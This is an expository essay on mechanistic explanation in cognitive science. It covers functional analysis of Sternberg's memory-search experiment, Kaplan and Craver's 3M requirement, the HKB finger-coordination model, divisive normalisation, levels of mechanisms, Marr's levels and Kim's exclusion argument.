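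The philosopher Jaegwon Kim doubted that such generalisations are reliable, and used jade as an example. "Jade" is the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and share some other properties. Because they have different causal powers, a discovery about jadeite may not hold for nephrite. Similarly, if two systems search a list by different physical means, what we learn about one may not apply to the other.

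Sternberg's results suggest that Kim's worry applies to some generalisations but not others. In any system that searches a list serially and exhaustively, with the same average time for each comparison, search time increases linearly with the length of the list. This follows from how the operations are organised, whatever the parts are made of. The average of 37.9 milliseconds per comparison doesn't follow from that organisation, so we shouldn't expect a computer to share it. A functional analysis can therefore explain the linear increase in many different systems, but a psychologist would have to look at the parts to explain why each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds.

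Mechanists accept that capacities are multiply realisable, and Barberis argues that this leaves Piccinini and Craver with a dilemma. Modellers often have to choose between describing one system precisely and describing many systems at once. If mechanists value generality, they can't fault a functional analysis for omitting structural details to achieve it. If they don't value it, functional analysis isn't a kind of mechanistic explanation, because its aims are different. Piccinini and Craver could reply that an explanation is mechanistic because of what it describes, not because of what its author values. But they would still have to admit that an incomplete explanation can be adequate for some purposes.

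Piccinini and Craver deny psychology's autonomy only in a limited sense. They reject the idea that psychologists and neuroscientists give different kinds of explanation, so that neither would need to take account of the other's. According to Barberis, they still allow psychologists to choose which phenomena to explain, which experiments to perform, which concepts to use and exactly how evidence from neighbouring fields should constrain their theories. Barberis thinks this already makes psychology quite autonomous.

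### What psychologists do and what they should do

*The Distinctness Question* is sympathetic to Piccinini and Craver's conclusion that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, but objects to the kind of argument they use to defend it. The conclusion is *descriptive* because it concerns what psychologists are doing when they explain something. Piccinini and Craver support it by arguing that functional analyses would be poor explanations unless they described components. That is a *normative* argument about how psychologists should explain things, which they may not always do in practice.

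On this reading, whether an explanation is a mechanism sketch depends on what the psychologist intends. Sternberg's account was a sketch if he used "comparison" as a placeholder for whatever part of the brain does the comparing, but not if the word referred only to an operation. Intentions are hard to discover, so *The Distinctness Question* suggests looking at how psychologists' vocabulary changes over time. If they gradually replaced functional terms with names for parts of the brain, this would be evidence that the functional terms had been placeholders.

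Catherine Stinson has described several cases from research on attention and memory in which psychologists did not make this replacement. *The Distinctness Question* argues that her cases are not a refutation, because a psychologist could intend to refer to a part of the brain without ever learning its name. It also suggests that growth in neuroscience and its funding may lead more psychologists to treat their functional terms as placeholders.

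However, the objection assumes that intentions are central, which Piccinini and Craver needn't accept. According to Piccinini's blog post, their view is that psychologists and neuroscientists describe aspects of the same mechanisms. This could be true even if no psychologist had thought about it, just as people described water for thousands of years without intending to describe H₂O. The objection is more damaging if they also want to say that psychologists already see their work this way. In van Bree's account, researchers in cognitive neuroscience first connect a computation with the brain and then look for the mechanism, working out how interactions between parts produce the computation. Van Bree recommends a shift towards this second stage, arguing that it would help the field meet its aims.

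### Whether tasks depend on mechanisms

Rumana thinks that Piccinini and Craver's argument is better than its critics allow, and reconstructs it in a weaker form that is easier to defend. It applies only to explanations of everything that made a difference to one person's behaviour on one occasion:

1. Functional analyses and mechanistic explanations of this sort both represent how a person's behaviour depends on events involving parts of that person.
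2. If two explanations represent the same kind of dependence, they belong to the same kind.
3. Therefore, these functional analyses and mechanistic explanations belong to the same kind.

This version avoids the objections from contrastive questions and multiple realisation. Rumana nevertheless doubts that functional analyses represent only what happens inside a person, because they may also represent the task. In Sternberg's experiment, marks in front of the participant stood for digits, the digits stood for numbers, and whether the test number was on the list determined which lever was correct. The participant's operations correspond to this structure: seeing the marks, representing the numbers, working out whether the test number was on the list, reaching a verdict and pulling a lever. On Rumana's account, a functional analysis shows how people's operations correspond to the task, and so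 explains how they manage to answer correctly.

Whether this makes functional analysis a separate kind of explanation depends on what a task is. If a task is whatever a mechanism does, or whatever it evolved to do, mentioning the task adds nothing to an explanation of the mechanism. But Rumana suggests that whether an answer is correct may depend on the situation and the instructions, and on abstract things such as numbers and truths, none of which can be part of a mechanism in the participant's head. If so, the premise that functional analyses represent only the workings of a person's parts is false.

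There is good reason to think that correctness doesn't depend only on the participant. Two people might search their memories in exactly the same way and pull the left lever whenever they find a match. If one has followed the instructions but the other has misheard them and should have pulled the right lever, only the first is correct, although the same process took place in both. A mechanist could grant this and say that the instructions are simply another fact about the person's surroundings, so no abstract objects are needed. Rumana doesn't claim to have settled this question, only to have shown that the argument depends on it. In a companion paper, Rumana argues that fully explaining why people succeed at a task more often than chance requires both the mechanism and an account of how it fits the task.

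Sternberg's experiment is an awkward example for this purpose, though. Sternberg set out to explain the rise in response times, whereas Rumana takes him to have been explaining why people's answers were correct. Sternberg used the low error rate mainly to justify assuming that people had the right digits in memory, and excluded their mistakes from the analysis. To explain the rise in response times, we need to know that people were searching a list, but what makes one lever the correct one matters much less. Rumana's account seems to fit research into how people get things right better than research into how long they take.

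### A proposed atlas of cognitive mechanisms

Pirrone and Tsetsos (2023), in *Toward an Atlas of Canonical Cognitive Mechanisms*, complain that cognitive science has provided surprisingly few insights into mechanisms despite much work. They blame cognitive scientists for trying to explain complex behaviour with theories that have so many adjustable parameters that the data can't determine which is right. Researchers then defend their theories by arguing that the behaviour is optimal or the theory biologically plausible, but Pirrone and Tsetsos consider both notions elusive.

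They propose that cognitive scientists start with simpler phenomena and build an atlas of elementary cognitive operations. Later work would show how these operations combine to produce complex behaviour. Such an atlas might provide the catalogue of mental operations that Bechtel says is missing. In mechanist terms, however, it would list activities without the parts that perform them, so Piccinini and Craver would presumably regard it as a collection of mechanism sketches.

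Sternberg's task is about as simple as a memory task can be, yet psychologists took years to realise that two very different kinds of search could produce the same results. Choosing simpler phenomena therefore doesn't guarantee that the data will favour one theory. But the task's simplicity let Townsend work out exactly when the rival models agree and which experiments could separate them. This would be much harder for a theory with dozens of adjustable parameters.

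## Models that explain and models that only describe

Serial and parallel models of memory search can predict the same response times, so a model can fit the data perfectly without describing what happens inside the person. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* gives a similar example from astronomy. Ptolemy's models trace the paths of the planets across the night sky but do not explain why the planets follow them. Craver also mentions a machine that plays noughts and crosses and is built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. Nobody thinks a blueprint of its parts explains how people play.

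### The 3M requirement

Craver and David Kaplan call a model of a mechanism *phenomenal* if it describes the mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates them, but none of the relevant causal structure inside. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) gives a verbal equivalent, the statement that the hippocampus encodes memories because it has a memory-encoding function, which is no more informative than saying that opium makes people sleep.

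Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed a requirement to separate such models from explanatory ones. They called it *model-to-mechanism mapping*, or 3M. In a successful explanatory model in cognitive or systems neuroscience:

- the model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon;
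- the dependencies that the model posits among these variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

A model of the nerve impulse, for example, would meet the first condition if its variables stood for things like the number of open sodium channels and the voltage across the membrane. It would meet the second if the voltage in the model depended on the channels as it does in a real neuron.

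### Two fingers in rhythm

Kaplan and Craver applied 3M to a well-known model of movement based on a simple experiment. A person wags both index fingers so that one bends while the other straightens, and gradually speeds up. At a certain rate, the fingers spontaneously start to bend and straighten together. If they start out moving together, they continue to do so whether the person speeds up or slows down.

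Each finger moves in a repeating cycle, and its phase is how far through the cycle it is, expressed as an angle. The *relative phase*, φ, is the difference between the two fingers' phases. It is 0 when the fingers move together (in-phase) and π radians, or 180 degrees, when they move in opposition (anti-phase). According to Bingham, people can stably produce only these two patterns at their preferred rate, unless they have special skills such as those of a jazz drummer.

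In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published an equation for φ, now known as the HKB model. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, describe it as the minimal equation that is consistent with the observations:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The left-hand side is the rate at which the relative phase changes. Neither *a* nor *b* is negative, and the ratio *b*/*a* falls as the fingers move faster. Both sines are zero when φ is 0 or π, so either pattern continues as long as nothing disturbs it.

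To find out whether anti-phase movement is stable, suppose that something pushes the relative phase slightly away from π, to π + ε. For small ε,

sin(π + ε) = −sin ε ≈ −ε

sin 2(π + ε) = sin 2ε ≈ 2ε

Putting these into the equation gives

dε/dt ≈ aε − 4bε = (a − 4b)ε

The solution is

ε(t) = ε₀ e^((a − 4b)t)

where ε₀ is the size of the original disturbance. If *b*/*a* is greater than 1/4, then *a* − 4*b* is negative and the disturbance dies away. If *b*/*a* is less than 1/4, the disturbance grows and the fingers leave the anti-phase pattern. The same calculation around φ = 0 gives dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε, so disturbances to in-phase movement always die away. This is why the fingers switch in only one direction.

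The equation also predicts what happens before the switch. It has another resting point where cos φ = −*a*/4*b*, and this one is unstable. It marks how far a disturbance can push the fingers from anti-phase before they go to in-phase instead of recovering. Recovery from a small disturbance also takes longer as *b*/*a* approaches 1/4. If *a* stays constant, the figures are:

| b/a | Disturbance needed to cause a switch | Relative recovery time |
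|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 71° | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1 |
| 0.3 | 34° | 5 |
| 0.25 | any | no recovery |

People's movements always vary slightly at random. As the fingers speed up, they should therefore drift further from anti-phase and return more slowly, until a small variation tips them into in-phase movement. If the person then slows down, anti-phase movement becomes stable again, but the fingers stay in-phase because that pattern is stable too. Physicists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*.

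Fuchs and Kelso compare the model with the idea that the brain stores a program for each pattern and switches programs at a certain speed, as an automatic gearbox changes gear. Their model predicts slower recovery and larger fluctuations just before the switch, which the stored-program idea gives no reason to expect. They admit that a model has little value if it reproduces only what its builders put into it, and they defend theirs by pointing to further predictions like these. The model also applies to the combined movements of an arm and a leg, and to those of two people who watch each other move.

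### Explaining the switch or the equation

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, treat dynamical explanation as an alternative to mechanistic explanation. For them, a model like HKB explains because it predicts behaviour accurately and brings many cases under one description, whether or not anyone can match its variables to parts. (They also doubt that one can always divide a cognitive system into parts.)

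Kaplan and Craver reply that HKB only describes how the fingers move. Relative phase is a feature of that movement, which is what we want to explain, and neither *a* nor *b* stands for any part of the brain or body. They call the opposing view "predictivism". Gervais connects predictivism with the "mere description" worry about dynamical models. The worry is that these models are supposed to explain by deriving future states from regularities and starting conditions. This is very close to the covering-law model of explanation, on which a flagpole's shadow could explain its height.

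The flagpole comparison is not quite fair, because making someone move faster changes how their fingers coordinate, whereas changing the length of a shadow does nothing to the flagpole. HKB therefore describes a causal relation and can be used to answer some questions about what would happen under an intervention. Siegel and Craver accept that such a model, like the gas law, can help explain a particular event, though not the regularity it describes.

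Siegel and Craver say the same about Bayesian models of perception, which describe how people combine what reaches their senses with what they expect. Michael Rescorla had used these models as examples of non-mechanistic explanation. They agree that such a model can explain why someone saw a green circle on a particular occasion, by citing the light that reached the eye and the person's earlier experience. But they deny that it explains why the visual system follows Bayes' rule.

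If we treat HKB in the same way, the increase in speed explains why a person's fingers switched when they did. The equation also links several features of the behaviour, since a pattern that gradually loses its stability must recover more slowly from disturbances before it switches. But the fall in *b*/*a* as the fingers speed up is an assumption, and we would have to look at the nerves and muscles to explain it, so Kaplan and Craver seem to me right about the constitutive question.

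The equation also fits two people, which can support either side. It suggests that HKB captures something general about coordination, as Chemero and Silberstein would expect. It also suggests that HKB doesn't describe any one mechanism, because two people, unlike two fingers, are linked partly by light travelling between them.

This does not apply to dynamical models as a class. In *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, Zednik (2011) challenges the common view that they all provide covering-law explanations. Supporters of that view often use HKB as an example, but other dynamical models use differential equations to describe how the parts of a mechanism change and affect one another.

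### Normalisation and efficiency

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects to 3M on different grounds, using models that explain why a neural system is organised as it is. One of them concerns cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. A cell that responds strongly to a vertical bar responds less if a horizontal bar appears on top of it, although the vertical bar is still there. In 1992 David Heeger accounted for this with an equation for *divisive normalisation*:

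R = E / (σ² + ΣE)

Here *R* is the cell's response, *E* is its own excitation, ΣE is the total excitation of the cells in its neighbourhood, including itself, and σ² is a constant. Suppose that σ² is 10 and that the vertical bar excites the cell by 40 but doesn't excite its neighbours. The response is 40/(10 + 40) = 0.8. If the horizontal bar then excites the neighbours by a total of 50, the response falls to 40/(10 + 90) = 0.4.

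In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini suggested how inhibition from neighbouring cells might perform this division. Later experiments counted against the suggestion, because a drug that blocks this kind of inhibition did not abolish the effect. But the equation remained useful, and by 2012 researchers had applied it to the retina, hearing, attention and the sense of smell in invertebrates. They also had evidence that different circuits perform the division in different ways. Carandini and Heeger concluded that normalisation is a *canonical neural computation*, a standard operation that nervous systems apply in many contexts.

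Chirimuuta argues that we can explain why normalisation is so common by what it achieves, but not by describing the circuits, since the circuits differ. If a bar excites one cell by 30 and another by 10, with σ² at 10 as before, their responses are 0.6 and 0.2. If a brighter bar multiplies both excitations by ten, the responses rise only to about 0.73 and 0.24, and the first is still three times the second. The cells can therefore indicate the angle of the bar over a wide range of contrasts without firing ten times as fast. Simulations by Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli also showed that normalisation makes the responses of different cells more independent, so that they repeat less of one another's information.

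A mechanist might regard Heeger's equation as a very abstract description of inhibition, but it is harder to regard Chirimuuta's other main example, the Gabor model, in this way. A cell in the visual cortex responds to light only in a small region, its receptive field, and light excites the cell in some strips of this region and inhibits it in others. The Gabor function, a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped curve, fits this pattern well, but none of its parameters refers to a part of a neuron or circuit, so by 3M it is a phenomenal model. John Daugman nevertheless used it in 1985 to propose that receptive fields have this shape because it minimises the combined uncertainty about where a stimulus is and how finely striped it is. If the brain needed only to locate stimuli, we would expect receptive fields of a different shape. The model therefore helps to answer a question about what would have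 been different, which is a standard that Kaplan and Craver accept.

But efficiency doesn't explain anything unless some process tends to make neurons efficient. Otherwise, the match between real receptive fields and the best possible ones might be a coincidence. Chirimuuta assumes that evolution, development or adaptation to recent stimuli supplies such a process, and leaves the details to other research. With that process included, the explanation cites earlier causes, just as an evolutionary account of why animals have hearts does.

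Mechanists can accept such explanations, and Siegel and Craver apply 3M only to constitutive explanations. Kaplan and Craver's original wording lacked this restriction, and Chirimuuta's examples are a good reason to add it. Wajnerman Paz (2017) also takes a middle position, holding that canonical computations require more than one kind of explanation but are compatible with some of what mechanists say about explanation in general.

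### The complaint about detail

If we added the details of one circuit to the normalisation equation, it would no longer apply to the others. Critics accuse mechanists of overlooking this loss of generality by assuming that a more detailed model always explains better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this "more details better" charge to a 2013 paper by Arnon Levy and Bechtel, himself a leading mechanist, and also cites work by Chirimuuta and by Robert Batterman and Collin Rice that makes the same charge.

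The charge concerns both *abstraction*, which means leaving things out, and *idealisation*, which means knowingly describing things inaccurately. Levy and Bechtel defend abstraction as part of mechanistic explanation. Suppose one gene switches on a second, and a third comes on only when both are active. The second gene takes time to become active, so a brief signal to the first will end too soon, and the third will respond only to lasting signals. This explanation depends on how the genes are connected, and naming them would add nothing.

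Batterman and Rice defend idealisation and argue that some models explain without accurately describing the causes at all. For example, physicists can model a flowing fluid as particles that hop between points on a grid. Real molecules don't do this, but physicists can show mathematically that the difference doesn't affect the large-scale flow. Batterman and Rice think the model explains the flow because of this demonstration, not because the grid resembles the fluid.

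Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, applies Batterman's idea to neurons. Some neurons with quite different ion channels all start firing slowly and speed up smoothly as the current into them increases. Mathematicians can reduce detailed models of these neurons to the same simple model, which shows that the differences between the channels don't matter for this behaviour. Ross concludes that the mechanist framework can't accommodate this explanation. A mechanist could answer that each detailed model describes a mechanism and that the reduction shows which of its features are relevant. That seems right for any single neuron, but it is less convincing for why the neurons all behave alike, because the explanation of their shared behaviour includes the reduction itself.

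Craver and Kaplan replied to the complaint in 2020. They deny that a model must include everything about a mechanism or that adding details always improves it. They say 3M requires only that a model include some details. They do think that adding *relevant* details makes an explanation more complete, but which details are relevant depends on the contrast we want to explain. Someone who asks why a cell's response halved instead of staying the same needs to know about the activity of its neighbours, but perhaps not which chemical carried the signal.

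Kaplan wrote in 2011 that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is too kind to the mechanists when it attributes the complaint to misreading. Ross attributes to Kaplan and Craver the more careful claim that models explain better as they include more relevant detail. Craver had acknowledged in 2006 that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit things. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* observe that this makes it unclear how to think about an ideal that perhaps nobody should try to reach.

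Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, offers a more practical standard. A model should include only causally relevant detail, and its completeness should be judged by the phenomenon it is meant to explain. Blue Brain, for example, is a project to simulate brain tissue in great biological detail. Unless its builders specify which phenomenon they want to explain, nobody can say which details the simulation needs or test whether it has succeeded.

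### What the weaker requirement excludes

If 3M demands only some detail, it might seem to admit every model. It still excludes Ptolemy's models, the gas law as an explanation of why gases expand, and the Gabor model as an explanation of how cells come to respond as they do. It would also exclude a neural network that reproduced people's answers in a memory test but whose units and connections corresponded to nothing in the brain. (Researchers now face this question with much larger networks.)

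However, a model needs very little detail to count as an explanation. James Woodward discusses networks that retrieve a whole memory from part of it, as people do when a few notes remind them of a song. Siegel and Craver say that such a network gives a genuine but incomplete constitutive explanation if it correctly represents how the brain's memory mechanism is organised, even without the specific neural parts. By that standard, Sternberg's account of memory search is also an explanation if people really compare the digits one after another, because it describes causal steps between the test digit and the response.

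Even the verdict on HKB becomes less certain. Fuchs and Kelso explain that one can derive the equation for relative phase from a model of two oscillators that influence each other. If we count the moving fingers as components and their influence on each other as a causal relation, this fuller model includes some mechanistic detail. Kaplan and Craver could answer that the finger movements are the phenomenon and that the model still doesn't describe what connects them. I think that is the better description, but the claim that "some details are necessary" doesn't establish it, because we first have to decide where the phenomenon ends and its mechanism begins.

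The requirement therefore identifies complete black boxes but does little to rank the remaining models. To rank them, mechanists need an account of which details are relevant, which brings back the unresolved problem of constitutive relevance. They also need to say at what level an explanation should stop, since neurons consist of molecules and molecules of atoms. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that mechanists have not constrained these choices enough to tell good explanations from bad ones. Relevance to a contrast is a partial answer. We can ignore differences between atoms when they don't affect whether a cell's response halves, but we need experiments to find out whether they do.

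### Several models for one mechanism

In a 2016 paper, Hochstein argues that mechanistic explanations are distributed over collections of models. It is a mistake, on this view, to expect any single model to provide one, because each model conveys only part of the information we need. Some of the models need not be mechanistic. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies this to memory, where different experiments and models reveal different aspects of one explanation that spans several levels.

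On this view, HKB can contribute to an explanation of coordination but is not one by itself. It specifies precisely what a model of the nerves and muscles has to produce, including the slower recovery before the switch. A proposed mechanism that switched patterns without first showing this slower recovery would be wrong, however much anatomy it included. Similarly, researchers know from the normalisation equation what operation to look for in a circuit, and considerations of efficiency suggest why they might find it in several.

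This removes much of the reason to argue over whether each model is mechanistic, but it doesn't make 3M redundant. A hundred phenomenal models of finger movement would not explain how the nervous system coordinates the fingers, so at least one model in the collection has to describe some of what happens inside the nervous system. Researchers also can't always combine the models into a single accurate one. One model may treat a neuron as a point while another depends on the shape of its branches, and both can be useful although they can't both be literally true. Anyone who relies on such a collection has to know which claims in each model to take seriously and which are simplifications.

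## Levels of mechanisms and levels of analysis

Before mechanists can say at what level an explanation should stop, they have to say what a level is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* calls the term "notoriously ambiguous", and arguments about the mind often slide from one meaning to another. Craver, in *Levels*, tells the meanings apart by asking what a scheme of levels ranks, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items at the same level. The answers for five common senses are roughly these:

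| Sense of "level" | What it ranks | What makes one item higher | What puts two items at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Objects | Being larger | Being about the same size |
| Science | Fields or theories | Roughly, studying larger or more composite things | No clear answer |
| Processing | Stages, such as areas of the visual system | Coming later in the flow of information | Coming at the same stage |
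| Marr's levels | Descriptions of one system | Describing what the lower level carries out | Answering the same kind of question |
| Mechanisms | Things together with what they do | Having the other as a component | Only a partial answer |

In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam tried to make several of these rankings coincide. They divided the world into elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies, and assigned each layer its own science, from particle physics up to economics. The rankings do not match well. Anatomists and electrophysiologists both study cells but disagree about which parts of a cell matter, and neuroscientists study everything from ions to the behaviour of whole animals. Astrophysicists study much larger things than economists, yet nobody places astrophysics above economics. Size is also a poor guide to which things can affect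 each other, since a five-millimetre louse can attach to a thirteen-metre whale.

### Levels of mechanisms

Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, define levels by composition alone. Suppose a mechanism S does something, ψ, and a thing X does something, φ. X's φ-ing is at a lower level than S's ψ-ing exactly when X, in φ-ing, is a component of S's ψ-ing. X must therefore be constitutively relevant to what S does, not just located inside S.

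Craver's main example is spatial memory. In a mouse that is learning to find the hidden platform in a water maze, it has at least four levels:

- A mouse learns where the platform is and swims to it.
- The mouse's hippocampus forms a map of locations and directions.
- Synapses, the junctions between neurons, become stronger in the hippocampus. They do this by *long-term potentiation* (LTP), in which rapid, repeated stimulation makes later signals cross the synapse more easily.
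- NMDA receptors, proteins in the membrane of the receiving neuron, open and let in calcium, which sets off the changes that strengthen the synapse.

Each of these activities is a component of the one above it, and one could continue down to the chemistry of the receptor. The explanation belongs to no single field of science. In *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, Craver describes the theory as an integrated sketch that links molecules, cells, brain regions and whole organisms.

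Only what contributes to the activity at the top of the list can appear below it. Ranking activities instead of objects solves a puzzle about parts of parts. Eric is part of a championship pool team and his hair is part of him, but his hair is not part of the team. The contraction of his arm muscles contributes to a shot, and the shot contributes to the team's victory, but his hair contributes to neither.

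Levels of mechanisms are therefore *local*, meaning that they rank things only within the mechanism for one phenomenon. A puffin's heart is at a lower level than the puffin's circulation, but not at a lower level than an elephant, because it contributes to nothing the elephant does. Similarly, a neuron in the hippocampus is neither above nor below a kidney. We also cannot say in advance how many levels a system has. A regular network of simple nodes, for example, may have no level between the nodes and the behaviour of the whole network.

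Craver gives only a necessary condition for two things to be at the *same* level. They must be components of the same mechanism, and neither may be a component of the other. He thinks sameness of level has no significance in his scheme, which is odd for a scheme of levels, and critics have emphasized this.

### Marr's levels and the cash register

David Marr, who studied vision, thought that neuroscientists were learning a great deal about the parts of the brain without understanding how it works. In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that one has to understand any information-processing system in three ways, using a cash register as an example.

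The *computational level* specifies what the system does and why. A cash register adds. To explain why it adds instead of, say, multiplying, Marr compared the rules of arithmetic with what we expect when we shop. As Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recount, one expectation is that the order in which the cashier rings up the goods doesn't change the total. In Marr's full list, buying nothing also costs nothing, paying for the goods in two lots costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels the purchase. In symbols:

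a + b = b + a

a + 0 = a

(a + b) + c = a + (b + c)

a + (−a) = 0

Addition satisfies all four, so it is the right operation for the job.

The *algorithmic level* specifies how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Suppose the prices are 27 and 15. A register that uses decimal digits can add 7 and 5, write 2, carry 1, and then add 1, 2 and 1 to get 4, which gives 42. A register that uses binary digits does the same computation by different steps, adding 11011 and 01111 to get 101010, which is 42 in binary.

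The *implementation level* describes the physical medium. Toothed wheels and transistors can both carry out the decimal method, and so can the brain of a child who learned it at school.

All three descriptions are about the whole register, so they are not levels of mechanisms. The decimal method is not a part of the adding in the way that a wheel is a part of the register. One can also give all three descriptions of a single part. The wheel for the units column computes the last digit of a sum and whether to carry, represents digits by its position, and consists of metal teeth. So someone who moves from describing the computation to describing the hardware has not moved from a whole to its parts.

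Craver adds that the same algorithm can carry out different computations in different contexts. A device that subtracts can be used to divide if its numbers stand for logarithms, because

log a − log b = log (a/b)

With base-10 logarithms, for instance, dividing 1,000 by 10 becomes 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 is the logarithm of 100. The user can switch from subtraction to division without changing anything inside the device.

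### Two attempts to combine the schemes

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, treat Marr's levels as three perspectives on one mechanism, none of which can replace the others. The computational perspective relates the mechanism to its environment, which determines what it needs to compute. The algorithmic perspective describes how the mechanism encodes information about that environment and how its parts work together. The implementation perspective describes the physical details.

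Not everyone reads Marr this way. Bechtel and Shagrir report that some philosophers regard computational descriptions as sketches awaiting mechanistic detail, while others take them to describe an ideal competence that real performance only approximates. Frances Egan takes computational descriptions mainly to specify a mathematical function. The logarithm example supports looking beyond the mechanism. Examining the device's wheels would reveal that it subtracts, but to learn that it divides, one has to look at how people use it. But researchers cannot settle the computational level before they study the mechanism. According to *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena*, specifying a phenomenon takes detailed empirical work, and researchers often revise the specification as they learn about the mechanism.

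Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, combines the schemes differently, in response to the loose way in which neuroscientists talk about "neural mechanisms". Van Bree finds that the term covers:

- parts of any size, from neurotransmitters to whole brain regions;
- parts that interact by complex rules, and parts that simply become active in a fixed order;
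- causes of cognition, and things that only correlate with it;
- parts that explain much of the variation in cognition, and parts with very small effects.

Van Bree uses "mechanism" more strictly, assigning Marr's computational level to the phenomenon and the algorithmic and implementational levels to the mechanism. A neural mechanism then consists of an algorithm and the parts of the brain that carry it out, so describing only one of them is not enough.

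On this standard, much successful research hasn't yet identified a mechanism. Suppose neuroscientists find four brain regions whose activity correlates, respectively, with processing the sounds, vocabulary, grammar and meaning of what someone hears. These are *neural correlates*. If stimulating each region disrupts only the corresponding process, they have found a *causal boundary* within which the mechanism must lie. If they also work out the order in which the regions affect one another, they have a *causal pathway*. To describe a *mechanism*, they would still need to explain how the neurons in a region process "dog" differently from "cat".

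A model by Mazurek and colleagues (2003) comes closer. Monkeys watched a display of random motion and moved their eyes to show whether the motion was mainly to the left or the right. In the model, some neurons in a visual area called MT respond to rightward motion and others to leftward motion. Neurons in another area, LIP, add up the difference between the two groups' firing rates over time, and the monkey responds when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the groups fire 40 and 30 times a second and the threshold is 5. The total grows by 10 a second, so the monkey decides in half a second. If weaker motion changes the rates to 36 and 34, the decision takes two and a half seconds. The model predicted the monkeys' choices, their reaction times and the activity of their neurons, and it suggests where an experimenter could intervene to change a choice.

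Van Bree's proposal gives neuroscientists a useful test of whether they have finished, but it pays less attention to Marr's question of *why* a system computes what it does. Shoppers' expectations help explain why a cash register adds, but they are not part of the phenomenon of adding or of the register's wheels. Bechtel and Shagrir include these expectations in their analysis. The proposal also leaves open how many levels down an explanation should go, since each neuron in MT contains mechanisms of its own. Van Bree accepts this, and denies that either Marr's scheme or the philosophers' definition gives small parts a special status.

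### Whether a whole can act on its own parts

People often describe wholes as affecting their parts, as when they say that Hal's muscle cells began to use more glucose because he started a tennis match. Such cases seem to involve *top-down causation*, in which a higher level acts on a lower one. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, accept the statement about Hal but deny that a whole has caused a change in its own parts.

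Their first reason is that a cause must be distinct from its effect, and Hal's playing already includes the work of his muscle cells. Some philosophers also hold that a cause passes something, such as energy, to its effect, but any energy in the cells is already in Hal. Kim raised a problem about timing. If the state of the whole causes the state of a part at the same moment, and vice versa, each state must exist before the other can occur. A delay would break this circle. Even then, causation usually runs in one direction, whereas a whole and its parts depend on each other.

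Craver and Bechtel admit that none of this is decisive, because someone could adopt a more permissive idea of causation. They see no need to, and explain such cases as *mechanistically mediated effects*, which combine ordinary causation between components with the constitution of the whole by its parts. Hal's playing consists partly of nerve signals that reach his muscles. The signals make the muscles contract, which uses up ATP and leaves a related molecule, ADP. The extra ADP allows the reactions that break down glucose to go ahead. Every causal step runs from one component to another, and "playing tennis changed his cells" is a convenient summary of these steps and the constitutive relation.

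In simpler cases, the parts are carried along with the whole. When Ignatius pushes a cart of hot dogs to the corner, the hot dogs arrive too, but the cart's movement doesn't cause theirs. Moving the cart and moving its contents are one job, so he would be overcharging if he asked for a separate fee for each.

The same analysis applies from the bottom up. If a general's heart stops, this causes her other organs to lose their supply of oxygen and stop working. The failure of her organs doesn't then cause her death, because her death consists in that failure. A virus can cause her death in the ordinary way because, although it is much smaller than she is, it was never one of her components.

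Claims about what causes LTP can easily mislead because the term can refer to a result or a process. If "LTP" means the strengthened synapse at the end, the opening of NMDA receptors causes it. If it means the whole process that starts with repeated stimulation, the opening is one stage of it and so can't cause it. An experimenter who opened the receptors directly might strengthen the synapse without the earlier stages.

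Amin, in *The Philosopher's Error*, thinks it is too hasty to call causation from wholes to parts unintelligible. Amin uses causal constraints to argue that a whole can enter into other relations as well as constitution. A cell might, for example, constrain the molecules inside it by limiting where they can go. Craver and Bechtel could answer that the limiting is done by the membrane, which is itself a part of the cell. Refuting them would require an example of a constraint that no part or arrangement of parts imposes.

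### Kim's exclusion argument

Craver and Bechtel assume that higher-level things have effects of some kind, and ask only whether those effects can include changes in their own parts. Kim's *exclusion argument* challenges the assumption. Suppose a mouse turns left because it remembers where the platform is, and that some detailed physical state of its brain *realises* the memory, so that being in that state is what having the memory amounts to on this occasion. The argument then runs:

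1. *Distinctness:* the memory is not identical with the physical state, because a different physical state could realise the same memory.
2. *Closure:* any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The turn is a physical event, and the physical state of the mouse's brain is sufficient for it.
3. *Exclusion:* an event doesn't have two distinct sufficient causes at once unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets strike a victim's heart at the same moment.
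4. *No overdetermination:* the turn isn't a case of this sort.

It follows that the memory doesn't cause the turn. Since most people think that memories do affect behaviour, Kim took the argument as a reason to stop treating mental states as distinct from physical states and to reduce them to physical states instead.

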